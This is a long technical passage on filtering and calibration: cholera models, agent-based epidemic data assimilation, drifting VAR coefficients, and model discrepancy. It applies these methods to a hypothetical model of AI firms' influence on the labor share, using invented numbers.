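King, Ionides and colleagues (2008), in *Inapparent infections and cholera dynamics*, applied iterated filtering to 600 monthly counts of cholera deaths from each of 26 districts of Bengal, covering 1891 to 1940. The records contain deaths but not infections, so the numbers of susceptible, infected and immune people were hidden states. In the main model, people go from susceptible to infected to immune and back to susceptible, and infection comes both from other people and from bacteria in the environment. King and colleagues fitted the model to each district separately with 10,000 particles and 80 passes, then refined the best fits with 30,000 particles.

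They used profile likelihoods to measure uncertainty. The analyst fixes one parameter, finds the best values for the others, records the log likelihood, and repeats this over a range of values for the fixed parameter. Values whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. A sharp peak in the profile means the data determine the parameter, while a flat profile means the other parameters can compensate for almost any value of it.

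For the district of Dacca (now Dhaka), the profile put the duration of immunity at 2 to 12 weeks, although researchers had widely believed that it lasted 3 to 10 years. Ionides and colleagues had themselves fixed this duration in their 2006 analysis of the Dhaka deaths, to reduce problems with multiple maxima and poorly identified parameters, and had used ten years in their simulations. Fixing a parameter can make a model easier to fit, but it can also hide the most interesting result.

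The model also implied that only about 1 infection in 250 was fatal, although more than half of hospitalized patients had historically died. Most infections must therefore have been mild and unrecorded. These mild infections made many people immune for a few weeks, which would explain how outbreaks could begin explosively and soon stop.

King and colleagues then fitted a second model, in which some exposures give brief immunity without making a person contagious. Its profiles showed that the data only weakly determined five parameters: the chance that an exposure leads to a contagious infection, the recovery rate, the death rate of the infected, and the rates at which long-lasting and short-lasting immunity fade. The data could still determine some combinations of these parameters, including the share of contagious infections that end in death and the average number of people one case infects,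 which was about 1.5 in both models.

However, even a well-determined combination depends on the model. The estimated fatality was 0.4% in the main model and 34% in the model with two kinds of infection, partly because the second model leaves mild infections out of the count. The data as a whole did not clearly favor either model. The method could therefore show from $15{,}600$ monthly counts that immunity was short-lived and hidden infections were common, but not whether people with hidden infections were contagious.

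Newer evidence partly supports this account. *Clinical surveillance systems obscure the true cholera infection burden in an endemic region* reports that two sources could explain infections in Sitakunda, a coastal area of Bangladesh. One rose and fell with the cases at health facilities, and the other was constant. These sources resemble the human and environmental ones in the Bengal model, but the paper doesn't test the estimated duration of immunity.

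### Fitting agent-based epidemic models to totals

Health agencies mostly report totals, while an agent-based model tracks individuals. Many different sets of infected people give the same total, so no filter can recover who was infected. Two recent projects instead try to correct the model's totals and parameters.

*Data Assimilation for Robust UQ within Agent-Based Simulation on HPC Systems* (Spannaus, Moon and colleagues, 2025) paired an agent-based model with a bootstrap filter of 16,384 particles. Each particle was a run of a much simpler model that divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered groups and lets the transmission and recovery rates vary over time. In the first test, the agent-based model simulated 4,000 people, all in contact with one another, and produced daily infection counts for 50 days. The filter captured the general course of the outbreak, but its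 estimates of both rates were noisy.

Shortly after the second week, the estimated distribution of infections had several peaks, which merged into one as more data arrived. A filter that stored only a mean and covariance would have missed the separate peaks. The recovery rate remained poorly determined. In the streaming test, the agent-based model sent its counts to the filter each week and received new rates. The filter recovered from a starting transmission rate that was thousands of times too low, but it put the infection peak too late and too high. This test is weaker evidence than a test against an independent outbreak, because the simulation that supplied the data was also using the filter's estimates.

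To avoid weight degeneracy, *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of filter, which turns forecast totals into random noise and then uses the new observations to help turn the noise into corrected totals. The filter estimates parameters by giving more weight to those from runs whose forecasts were closer to the corrected totals. Finally, it changes the disease status of randomly chosen agents until each run matches its corrected totals.

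The main test placed 4,000 agents on a grid divided into 100 blocks, each with its own unknown transmission and recovery rates. The filter therefore had 200 parameters to estimate. It used 100 model runs, started from guesses that were deliberately too high, and received infected and resistant counts with 10% noise for 30 steps. Liang and colleagues compared three versions:

- With no correction, the forecast was far from the simulated truth.
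- With corrections to the states alone, the model tracked the outbreak during the 30 steps but deteriorated rapidly once the data stopped.
- With corrections to both states and parameters, the forecast of the totals stayed accurate to step 100, although errors in individual blocks grew.

A second test, with about 6,000 simulated people on a map of part of Toronto, gave a similar result. All the outbreaks and observations were synthetic, and the same model generated them and made the forecasts. The method resets the spread of the parameters to a preset width at every step, so the spread is not a reliable measure of how well the data constrain the parameters.

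The failure of the version that corrected only the states also matters for the labor share. In the previous section's example, the filter is stuck at $k = 0.05$ when the true value is 0.15. Regular corrections to the labor share would keep the error one quarter ahead to 0.2 points, but with pull steady at 2, a forecast eight quarters ahead would be off by 1.1 points.

The epidemic test had 6,000 counts for 200 parameters, or 30 counts per parameter. The labor share data has a higher ratio, with forty readings for one coupling, but may be less informative. A simulated outbreak can rise and fall within 30 steps, which shows the effect of both rates, while ten years of labor share data may contain only one slow decline.

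### What forty quarterly readings can support

Suppose that pull is known and stays at 2, that observation error and process noise have a combined variance of 0.24, as in the labor share section, and that the best estimate of $k$ after forty quarters is 0.14. The 95% interval from the data alone runs from about 0.06 to 0.22. Ten years of data could therefore show that pull lowers the labor share, but not that the loop is below its runaway threshold of 0.2.

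Without lobbying data, the profile is flat, because the labor share alone determines only $km$. The table shows how far the log likelihood falls below its maximum in the two cases.

| $k$ | Fall with pull known | Best $m$ without lobbying data | Fall without lobbying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 8.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

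A particle filter only estimates the likelihood, so a flat profile looks jagged, and an analyst might mistake one of the bumps for a peak. The analyst can check by using more particles. If the error in each log likelihood is 0.5 with 1,000 particles, it falls to about 0.05 with 100,000, and a real peak would become clearer. If the profile only becomes smoother and stays flat, more computation won't help, and the analyst needs a different kind of observation, such as a lobbying series with a known relation to pull.

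Thresholds are even harder to estimate, because only quarters beyond the threshold provide information about what happens there. In the backlash example, if voters reacted in just four of the forty quarters, the estimate of their 0.4-point reaction would have a standard error of at least 0.2 points. If they never reacted, the profile for the threshold's position would be flat above the largest effect seen so far, and the data could not show whether a larger effect would cause a backlash.

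## Allowing coupling strengths to change over time

The estimates so far have treated $k$ as fixed, but it may well change over time. How far a unit of AI firms' pull lowers the labor share depends partly on what AI can do. If AI systems become able to handle more office work, the same tax break for automation will displace more workers. A new labor law could lower $k$ within a quarter, while changes in the habits of employers and workers would probably alter it over years. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their behavior to policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. Any of these changes can happen while an analyst is still collecting the data to estimate $k$.

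### Coefficients that follow a random walk

In the 1970s, Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott developed regression models whose coefficients change at random from one period to the next. Applied to the two-variable model, the idea gives

$$z_t = k_t\,p_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad k_t = k_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the observed effect of pull (the new loss minus nine-tenths of the old one), $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $u_t$ is the drift, or random change in $k$, that quarter. The coupling follows a random walk, so each quarter's value is the previous value plus $u_t$, with no tendency to return to a fixed level. If pull is known, the only extra step in the Kalman filter is to add the variance of $u_t$ to the variance of $k$ before each reading.

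Macroeconomists later extended the idea to vector autoregressions (VARs), sets of regressions in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. The two-variable model is a small VAR if the analyst can observe both states directly.

A random walk eventually crosses any limit. Primiceri's *Time Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy* (2004) treats this as harmless over a finite period. It is a bigger concern here because if $k$ drifts with a standard deviation of 0.02 a quarter, its change over ten years has a standard deviation of 0.13. A rise of that size would take a coupling of 0.10 past the runaway threshold of 0.20.

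### What drift costs

Suppose that pull is 2, the noise variance is 0.16 and the drift has a standard deviation of 0.02 a quarter, all invented values. One reading alone would determine $k$ with a variance of $0.16/2^2 = 0.04$. Write $M$ for the variance of $k$ just before a reading and $P$ for the variance just after it. Then

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{0.04}, \qquad M = P + 0.02^2$$

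In the long run, each reading removes exactly as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so $M$ and $P$ stop changing. Combining the two equations gives

$$M^2 - 0.0004\,M - 0.000016 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \approx 0.0042, \quad P \approx 0.0038$$

The standard deviation of $k$ therefore never falls below about 0.062, which is roughly the distance between an estimate of 0.14 and the threshold of 0.20. With that estimate, the probability that the loop is past its threshold would be 17% no matter how long the record is, compared with 16% under the original prior.

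If $k$ were constant, its standard deviation would reach 0.062 in about seven quarters and keep falling. With drift, 0.062 is the floor. The standard deviation comes within 5% of it in about three years, and after that new readings only make up for the information that drift removes from old ones. The filter moves its estimate of $k$ about 10% of the way toward the value implied by each new reading, so a reading loses half its influence in seven quarters.

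| Drift in $k$ per quarter | Typical change over ten years | Lowest standard deviation of $k$ | Quarters for a reading to lose half its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No floor | Never |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.031 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.044 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.062 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.085 | 3.5 |

The floor is roughly the square root of the drift times the error of a single reading, here $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.2} \approx 0.063$. Halving the error of each reading therefore lowers the floor by only about 30%. Reaching the earlier target of 0.02 would require $k$ to drift by no more than 0.002 a quarter, or about 0.02 over 24 years.

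Past values of $k$ can be estimated more precisely than the current one, because the estimate can use readings from both before and after the date. With the same numbers, the standard deviation for a quarter in the middle of a long record would be 0.045. This added precision is more useful for studying the past than for deciding what to do now.

### How changing volatility can look like drift

Cogley and Sargent (2002), in *Evolving Post-World War II U.S. Inflation Dynamics*, estimated a VAR for US inflation, unemployment and interest rates, letting the coefficients drift but holding the size of the random shocks constant. Christopher Sims and James Stock objected that this could exaggerate the drift. Inflation varied a great deal in the 1970s, either because the shocks were larger or because their effects lasted longer. A model with a constant shock size can attribute the variation only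 to longer-lasting effects, so it will find that the coefficients changed even if they did not.

The same thing could happen to $k$. Suppose its true value stays at 0.14, but an upheaval such as a pandemic triples the standard deviation of the noise for two quarters, from 0.4 points to 1.2. If both readings happen to be 1.2 points too high, a filter still set to 0.4 will raise its estimate to 0.25, well past the threshold, whereas one set to 1.2 for those quarters would raise it only to about 0.15.

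The standard remedy is stochastic volatility, which lets the size of the shocks follow a random walk of its own:

$$\log \sigma_t = \log \sigma_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Cogley and Sargent (2003), in *Drifts and Volatilities*, let the size of shocks change over time along with the model's coefficients, and found that both had changed. For example, unemployment shocks became about 40% smaller in the early 1980s. But much of the drift in the coefficients remained. Core inflation, the long-run rate implied by the coefficients at a given date, still rose from about 1.5% in the early 1960s to about 8% in the late 1970s, then fell to around 3%.

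They also found that three combinations of their model's 21 coefficients account for about 95% of the drift. If the six couplings in a fuller societal model drifted mainly because AI capability was growing, a modeler could estimate one shared drift instead of six separate ones.

Estimating stochastic volatility also requires data. Eight readings determine a noise variance only to within about 50%, so after two years of data from one quarterly series, a filter could easily miss a 50% increase in the variance.

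### Which side of the threshold was US monetary policy on?

Primiceri used similar data, from 1953 to 2001, to ask whether bad policy or bad luck caused the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. His model also lets the relations between variables within the same quarter drift. He found that the Federal Reserve had come to respond more strongly to inflation and unemployment, but that this made little difference to either. When he simulated the 1970s with the policy of 1991–1992, inflation and unemployment followed nearly the same paths. Larger shocks from outside monetary policy explained more of the high inflation and unemployment. Lucas's argument applies to this experiment, because people might have behaved differently under the later policy. Primiceri replies that a policy change with such small effects would have given them little reason to behave differently.

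In *Time-Varying Structural Vector Autoregressions and Monetary Policy*, Del Negro and Primiceri (2013) corrected an error in Primiceri's earlier algorithm. The algorithm estimates the model by drawing groups of unknowns in turn, and the original version drew one group at the wrong point in the cycle. The corrected estimates were qualitatively similar but smoother, so the error had caused some of the original movement. They warned that numerous other papers had used the same approach.

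According to the Taylor principle, a central bank should eventually raise interest rates by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, or inflation may become unstable. Primiceri's estimates of this response stay above one for the whole period. But Cogley and Sargent put the probability that it was above one in 1975 at only 21%, according to QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture that re-estimates their model. The two measures of the response differ somewhat, and Primiceri's prior favors slower drift.

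QuantEcon's lecture could not reproduce Cogley and Sargent's confidence about later years either. They gave a 92% probability that the response was above one in 1985, and the lecture gives 74%. The lecture found faster drift, which makes the coefficients at any one date less certain. Both models had over 150 quarters of fairly well-measured data, and their estimates still differ on which side of a threshold the policy was on. An analyst with forty quarters of labor share figures should expect less reliable estimates.

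Cogley and Sargent exclude every set of coefficients under which the economy would explode, on the grounds that a central bank would not choose such a policy. Copying this habit from the literature into a model of gradual disempowerment would be a serious mistake, because it would set the probability of a runaway loop to zero before the modeler saw any data.

### Choosing the drift rate

The floor depends on the drift rate, which nobody observes. Maximum likelihood, the obvious way to estimate it, often returns zero when the true drift is small, because a short record can by chance vary less than expected even under a constant $k$. The best-fitting drift variance would then be negative, which is impossible, so the estimate is set to zero.

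Even if $k$ drifts, forty quarters of data provide little evidence of it. If $k$ drifted by 0.02 a quarter, a comparison of its average over the first five years with its average over the next five would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. Cogley and Sargent similarly found that all but one of the usual tests for constant coefficients had little power to detect the drift in their model. A test that finds no change in $k$ is therefore weak evidence that $k$ is constant.

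In 1998, Stock and Watson proposed a way to estimate the drift rate that avoids the bias toward zero. The analyst computes a statistic that tests whether the coefficients are constant, then finds the drift rate at which half of simulated datasets would give a larger value. The estimate is still imprecise when the record is short.

A wrong choice can mislead in either direction. If $k$ drifts by 0.02 a quarter but is modeled as constant, the filter will report a standard deviation of 0.02 after 96 quarters, while its typical error will be about 0.12. If $k$ is constant at 0.14 but is modeled as drifting by 0.02 a quarter, the estimate will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.045. It would be above the threshold about 9% of the time, and each crossing might be mistaken for a real change in $k$.

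Bayesian econometricians usually give the drift rate a shrinkage prior, which favors little drift unless the data clearly support more. The prior matters most in large models. Primiceri's three-variable model needs 231 numbers just to describe how its lag coefficients drift. When he tried priors that favored more drift, the coefficients shifted to fit individual outliers, and the model's responses to shocks often exploded or had the wrong sign. He then compared 18 combinations of priors, and the data overwhelmingly favored one of those with the least coefficient drift. He didn't test lower values, so the data might have favored even less drift.

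His prior on the drift in these coefficients carries as much weight as forty observations. The data contain about 155, so the prior accounts for roughly a fifth of the estimate. Ten years of quarterly labor share data would provide only forty observations, and the same prior would then account for half.

A forgetting factor is simpler. Before each reading, the filter divides the variance of $k$ by a number $\lambda$ slightly below one. This is the same arithmetic as multiplicative inflation in an ensemble filter, so the standard deviation of $k$ again has a floor. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the floor is 0.02, and with $\lambda = 0.905$ it is the 0.062 derived above. Both values of $\lambda$ look reasonable, but an analyst who estimates $k$ at 0.14 could declare the society safe using the first and not using the second. A published estimate of $k$ should therefore include results for several drift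 rates.

### Gradual drift, sudden breaks and recurring regimes

A new law might change $k$ all at once. Suppose $k$ jumps from 0.10 to 0.25 in a single quarter and the filter assumes a drift of 0.02. The estimate will take 11 quarters on average to reach the threshold of 0.20, although the loop has been running away since the jump. The analyst would see a smooth rise over several years and might attribute it to changing habits.

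A model with a single break makes the opposite mistake. If $k$ rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.25 over ten years, the best-fitting break is a jump near the middle, from about 0.14 to about 0.21. Readers of the results would then wrongly attribute the change to whatever happened that year. The model would also put the current value at 0.21 when it is 0.25 and still rising.

Regime-switching models let the coefficients jump among a few fixed sets of values. Cogley and Sargent point out that such a model either keeps returning to the same few regimes or allows a permanent change only once. Coefficients that follow a random walk can't jump, but they can change permanently many times. QuantEcon reports that when Sims and Zha fitted switching models to US data, the best one let only the size of the shocks change. The main worry about using regimes to model AI's effects is that the next regime may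 not resemble any in the record.

Primiceri argues that breaks suit changes in policy better than changes in private behavior, because millions of people do not all adjust at the same moment. A filter could allow for both gradual change and breaks by normally assuming a drift of 0.02 and raising it to 0.10 in the quarter when a major labor or lobbying law takes effect. Its estimate would then move about 26% of the way toward the value implied by the next reading, instead of 10%. The modeler should choose those quarters from the legislative calendar before seeing the labor share data, because otherwise they could treat any surprising figure as a break.

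Some changes recur in cycles. Lobbying, for example, may work differently in election years. *An approach to periodic, time-varying parameter estimation using nonlinear filtering* divides the seasonal cycle of measles transmission into segments and estimates one constant for each, because a random walk would not keep the cycle regular. Estimating $k$ separately for each of the eight quarters in a two-year election cycle would leave only five readings per value in a decade, with a standard error of 0.09. Estimating only two values, one for election years and one for other years, would reduce the standard error to 0.045.

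### Do drifting coefficients improve forecasts?

The evidence from economics is mixed. *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts* (2025) says that Sims drastically improved inflation forecasts with a 1993 model whose coefficients and variances both changed over time. But Primiceri cites 1996 work by Stock and Watson in which models with a lot of built-in drift forecast poorly. The New York Fed's redesigned nowcast lets volatility change, but it still missed badly when rerun on the pandemic quarters.

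Since the pandemic, some econometricians have questioned the random walk itself, because it adjusts too smoothly to abrupt shocks. An alternative is to tie the coefficients to something observable. A modeler could write

$$k_t = k_0 + g\,a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the share of firms using AI and $k_0$ and $g$ are constants. The uncertainty about two constants keeps shrinking as data arrive, so there is no floor. But if something other than adoption is changing $k$, the filter will become confident in a wrong answer. Many things besides AI adoption are also rising steadily, and forty quarters would not separate them.

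Forecasts of the labor share are a poor way to choose between a constant and a drifting $k$. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, of one-quarter-ahead forecasts after ten years of data in the two-variable model with pull at 2.

| | Filter assumes constant $k$ | Filter assumes drift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| **$k$ is constant** | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| **$k$ drifts by 0.02 a quarter** | 0.43 | 0.42 |

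Correctly assuming that $k$ is constant or that it drifts improves the forecast by about 0.01 points, because most of the error is noise that neither filter can predict. The assumption has a much larger effect on the estimate of $k$. If $k$ drifts, the filter that assumes it is constant typically misestimates it by 0.08 but calculates an error of 0.03. Detecting that mistake from forecasts would take far more than ten years, so it is safer to run both filters and publish both estimates of $k$.

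## Detecting a wrong model behind well-fitting parameters

A filter whose equations leave something out can still forecast well, because it adjusts its parameters until the forecasts match the readings. This adjustment, called parameter compensation, mixes the effect of whatever is missing into the parameter estimates, and the calculated uncertainty of those estimates still shrinks as readings accumulate.

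Suppose that something outside the two-variable model, such as offshoring, lowers the labor share by 0.1 points every quarter. Let the true coupling be $k = 0.14$, with pull steady at 2 and a noise variance of 0.16. The observed effect then averages

$$0.14 \times 2 + 0.1 = 0.38$$

Pull is the only part of the filter's model that can account for this, so the estimate of $k$ approaches $0.38/2 = 0.19$. That is 0.05 too high, and more readings don't correct it. The table shows the average result from the usual prior, which has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

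| Quarters of data | Estimate of $k$ | Reported standard deviation | Error in reported standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.175 | 0.041 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.182 | 0.030 | 1.4 |
| 96 | 0.186 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 0.189 | 0.010 | 4.9 |

After ten years, the filter would assign a 27% probability to the loop being past its threshold of 0.2. If the equations included the missing cause at its true size, that probability would be about 2%.

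The forecasts would not reveal this mistake, because a forecast effect of 0.38 is right on average. It would become apparent only when someone acted on the estimate. If a government removed AI firms' pull entirely, the quarterly loss would fall by 0.28 points instead of the 0.38 the model predicts.

### When pull changes, the bias looks like drift

The bias in $k$ is $0.1/p$, so it changes whenever pull does. If pull rises from 1 to 4 over ten years, the value of $k$ that fits the data falls from 0.24 to 0.165. A filter that lets $k$ drift will follow this decline with some delay. An analyst might conclude that a runaway loop had become stable, although the true $k$ never moved. The fitted $k$ is also lowest, and therefore most reassuring, when AI firms have the most influence. If instead the missing cause grew from 0.1 to 0.3 points while pull stayed at 2, the fitted $k$ would rise from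 0.19 to 0.29.

In principle, a change in pull can also expose the error, because the effect of a real coupling grows with pull and the effect of the missing cause does not. The analyst can add a constant to the equation for the missing cause and estimate it alongside $k$. But with forty readings spread evenly over pulls from 1 to 4, the standard error of that constant is 0.19, almost twice the constant's true size. Cutting it to 0.05 would take about 600 quarters of readings.

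### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied parameter compensation in an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The model is $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency, with a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses more at higher effort:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

At an effort of 4, friction takes about 17% of the output. O'Hagan's talk on the work, *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (2015), gave the estimates of $\beta$ that result from ignoring friction, with standard deviations in brackets.

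| Readings | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and almost 7 with 91. The one estimate close to 0.65 is close by chance, since unlimited data from the same range would give 0.605. The bottom row also shows how false drift arises, because if someone ran the machine at gradually heavier loads, its efficiency would appear to decline even though $\beta$ is constant.

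A model can forecast better and still estimate a parameter worse, as in O'Hagan's other example, where an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. With 91 readings from the early part of the process, the fitted model put the peak temperature at 19.4 and its time at 5.0, when the true values were 12.2 and 2.2. Readings that extended past the peak gave a good estimate of the peak temperature, 11.9, but the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.8 against a true value of 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.19.

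### Adding a discrepancy term

The standard remedy comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who wanted predictions that correct for a model's inadequacy and include all the sources of uncertainty. They illustrated their method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk. For the simple machine, it gives

$$z_i = \beta x_i + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

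where $z_i$ is a reading, $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error, and $\delta$ is the discrepancy, an unknown curve for whatever the model gets wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the curve a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves, here centered on zero.

When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan added this term, predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more readings. The estimate of $\beta$ became much less certain, and more readings no longer narrowed it around a wrong value, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. The data stopped at an effort of 4, and predictions at an effort of 6 did not improve with more readings.

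This happens because any value of $\beta$ fits perfectly with a suitable discrepancy. If the analyst chooses $\beta = 0.5$, the discrepancy $\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - 0.5x$ makes up the difference. Unlimited data would reveal $\zeta$ within the observed range, but not how to divide it between $\beta x$ and $\delta(x)$. The prior on the discrepancy can therefore affect the parameter estimate however much data arrives, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026).

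Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they put knowledge about friction into the prior. They assumed that the machine is ideal at very low effort and loses more to friction as effort rises, so they required the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the slope to be negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. O'Hagan adds that predicting outside the range of the data requires even better prior knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves there.

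A modeler of AI's effects would need comparable knowledge of the other causes of labor share decline. The simplest discrepancy is a constant $b$. With pull fixed at 2, the data then determine only the sum $2k + b$. If the prior for $b$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, even unlimited data would give an estimate for $k$ of 0.172 with a standard deviation of 0.045.

In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) present a version in which the data determine the parameter if the modeler fixes the average discrepancy in advance, and they suggest zero as the default. In their first test, the discrepancy was a full sine wave, which averages zero, and 31 readings gave an estimate of 2.997 for a true value of 3. For the labor share, the average discrepancy is 0.1 points, but nobody knows this, so using the default of zero would bring back the original error.

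### Checking the innovations

If a filter's equations and variances are right, its innovations average zero, are uncorrelated over time, and vary as much as the filter predicts. An analyst can check these properties each quarter with very little effort. The results are easiest to read when each innovation is divided by its predicted standard deviation. The third column gives the rough range in which a correct filter's results would fall 95% of the time over forty quarters.

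| Check | Expected | Range due to chance | Likely meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average innovation | 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 | A missing cause or a wrong baseline |
| Correlation between successive innovations | 0 | −0.31 to 0.31 | Positive: gain too low, or a missing cause that lasts several quarters. Negative: gain too high |
| Average squared innovation | 1 | 0.61 to 1.48 | Above: noise set too low. Below: noise set too high |

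The third check is necessary because a filter can produce good estimates even when the error variances it assumes are badly wrong. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* demonstrates this with a single slowly changing state, whose process noise and observation error both have a variance of 1. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so setting both too low or too high by the same factor left the estimates unchanged. But the 95% intervals contained the true state only 36% of the time when the variances were too low, and 100% when they were too high.

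These checks would catch some missing causes. Suppose price inflation pushes the labor share up and down with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 80% of each quarter's effect carries over to the next. A filter whose model omits inflation would then have innovations with a correlation of 0.29 and an average square of 1.56. After forty quarters, each check would have about an even chance of detecting the omission.

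The three checks would almost certainly miss the steady 0.1-point effect. If pull is constant, $k$ absorbs the whole effect and all three checks pass. If pull rises from 1 to 4 and the filter holds $k$ constant, the estimate of $k$ settles near 0.176. The forecast effect is then 0.06 points too low at the start and 0.04 too high at the end, while the noise is 0.4 points. The resulting correlation is below 0.01.

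*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern across experimental conditions. Pull is the closest thing here to an experimental condition, so the analyst should plot the innovations against pull as well as against time.

A parameter estimate at the edge of its plausible range is another warning that the model may be wrong. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) gives a teaching example in which the true parameter was 0, but a fit that ignored the model's structural error returned −0.25, at the edge of the allowed range. The refitted World3 model, which had more workers than people available to work, may have had the same problem.

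Analysts can also disable the third check by accident if they tune the noise until the innovations have the right variance, because they may be treating a structural error as noise. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) describes a test that fitted a simplified model of blood pressure to data from a fuller one. As the gap between the models grew, the estimated resistance of the blood vessels became more biased and the estimated measurement noise increased.

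### Separating model error from observation error

A large innovation can come from a bad forecast or a bad reading, and its size alone does not show which. Filters therefore use the relation between successive innovations, an approach Mehra introduced in 1970.

The simplest case is a filter that forecasts no change in the labor share and accepts every published figure at face value. Its innovations are just the changes in the published figure. Each one contains a quarter of process noise, with variance $Q$, and two observation errors, one from each end, with variance $R$. Neighboring changes share one observation error with opposite signs. So if the true share follows a random walk,

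$$\text{variance} = Q + 2R, \qquad \text{covariance of neighbors} = -R$$

With the values from the first worked example, $Q = 0.08$ and $R = 0.16$, the variance is 0.40 and the covariance is −0.16. Setting $Q = 0.20$ and $R = 0.10$ would give the same variance, as would no process noise and $R = 0.20$, but the covariance rules out both alternatives.

It does so slowly, though. After forty quarters, the estimate of $R$ would be 0.16 with a standard error of 0.08, and that of $Q$ would be 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09, so ten years of data could not show that the process noise was different from zero.

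Weather services often use the Desroziers diagnostic as a shortcut. It multiplies each reading's difference from the forecast by its difference from the corrected estimate, and the average of these products should equal $R$. With a gain of 0.5 and an innovation variance of 0.32, the average is $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$, which matches $R$. But if larger forecast errors raised the innovation variance to 0.40, the average would be 0.20, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the readings had become less accurate. With a single indicator, the method splits any excess variance between forecast error and reading error according to the gain the filter already uses.

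Even successive innovations cannot separate observation error from model error when observation errors last for years, as those from annual revisions can, because such errors look exactly like real changes that last as long. The analyst then needs outside information about one of the two errors. Old data vintages provide some about observation error, so it makes sense to estimate $R$ from them and use the innovations only for $Q$.

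Discrepancy terms have a similar problem. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) notes that a large discrepancy with little measurement noise can fit about as well as a small discrepancy with a lot of noise. Even in runs that supplied the true discrepancy, the variables controlling its size and smoothness were still hard to estimate.

### Responses to a suspected missing cause

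The table compares five ways of handling the missing 0.1 points when pull stays at 2 and the true $k$ is 0.14. Each entry for $k$ gives the average estimate and its reported standard deviation.

| Response | $k$ after 40 quarters | Probability past threshold | $k$ with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.182 ± 0.030 | 27% | 0.190 ± 0 |
| Double the noise variance | 0.175 ± 0.041 | 27% | 0.190 ± 0 |
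| Add a bias term of 0 ± 0.1 | 0.167 ± 0.051 | 26% | 0.172 ± 0.045 |
| Add a bias term of 0.1 ± 0.03 | 0.136 ± 0.033 | 3% | 0.139 ± 0.015 |
| Add a bias term of 0 ± 0.1 and a separate estimate of $k$, 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.150 ± 0.031 | 6% | 0.154 ± 0.030 |

Extra process noise only delays the false confidence, because noise averages out over time and a steady bias does not. A vague bias term is more honest about the uncertainty, but hardly changes the probability. The large improvements come from outside information, either about the missing cause or about $k$ itself. (The example is generous in assuming that this information is correct. A confident prior centered on the wrong bias would do as much harm as leaving the bias out.)

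Natural experiments could provide a separate estimate. Suppose several US states narrowly adopt a tax break for automation that AI firms lobbied for, and similar states narrowly reject it. Inflation and offshoring affect both groups, so most of the difference between their labor shares should come from the tax break. This effect is only part of $k$, because the modeler also needs to know how much political influence it took to win the tax break. Firms moving between states could also make the effect look larger than it would be nationally.

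The remaining option is to run several rival models and weight them by how well they predict. The analyst updates the weights each quarter as in a particle filter, with whole models in place of particles. The weights change slowly when the models make similar predictions. If one model is right on average and another is off by 0.1 points every quarter, it takes about 96 quarters to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first. A model that can adjust its own $k$ would not stay off by 0.1 points for that long, so the weights would move even less. Because the weights add up to one, the best of several wrong models can get nearly all the weight and look certain to be right.

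### Rival models that fit equally well

Climate modelers have met this problem too. In 2007, Jeffrey Kiehl pointed out that models which reproduced twentieth-century warming about equally well differed by a factor of two or more in sensitivity, the warming they predicted from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The more sensitive models tended to assume a weaker total push on the climate, largely because they included more cooling from aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight. Because an error in the assumed push could offset an error in sensitivity, matching past warming did not show which models had the sensitivity right. The errors would stop offsetting each other in a future with more carbon dioxide and cleaner air.

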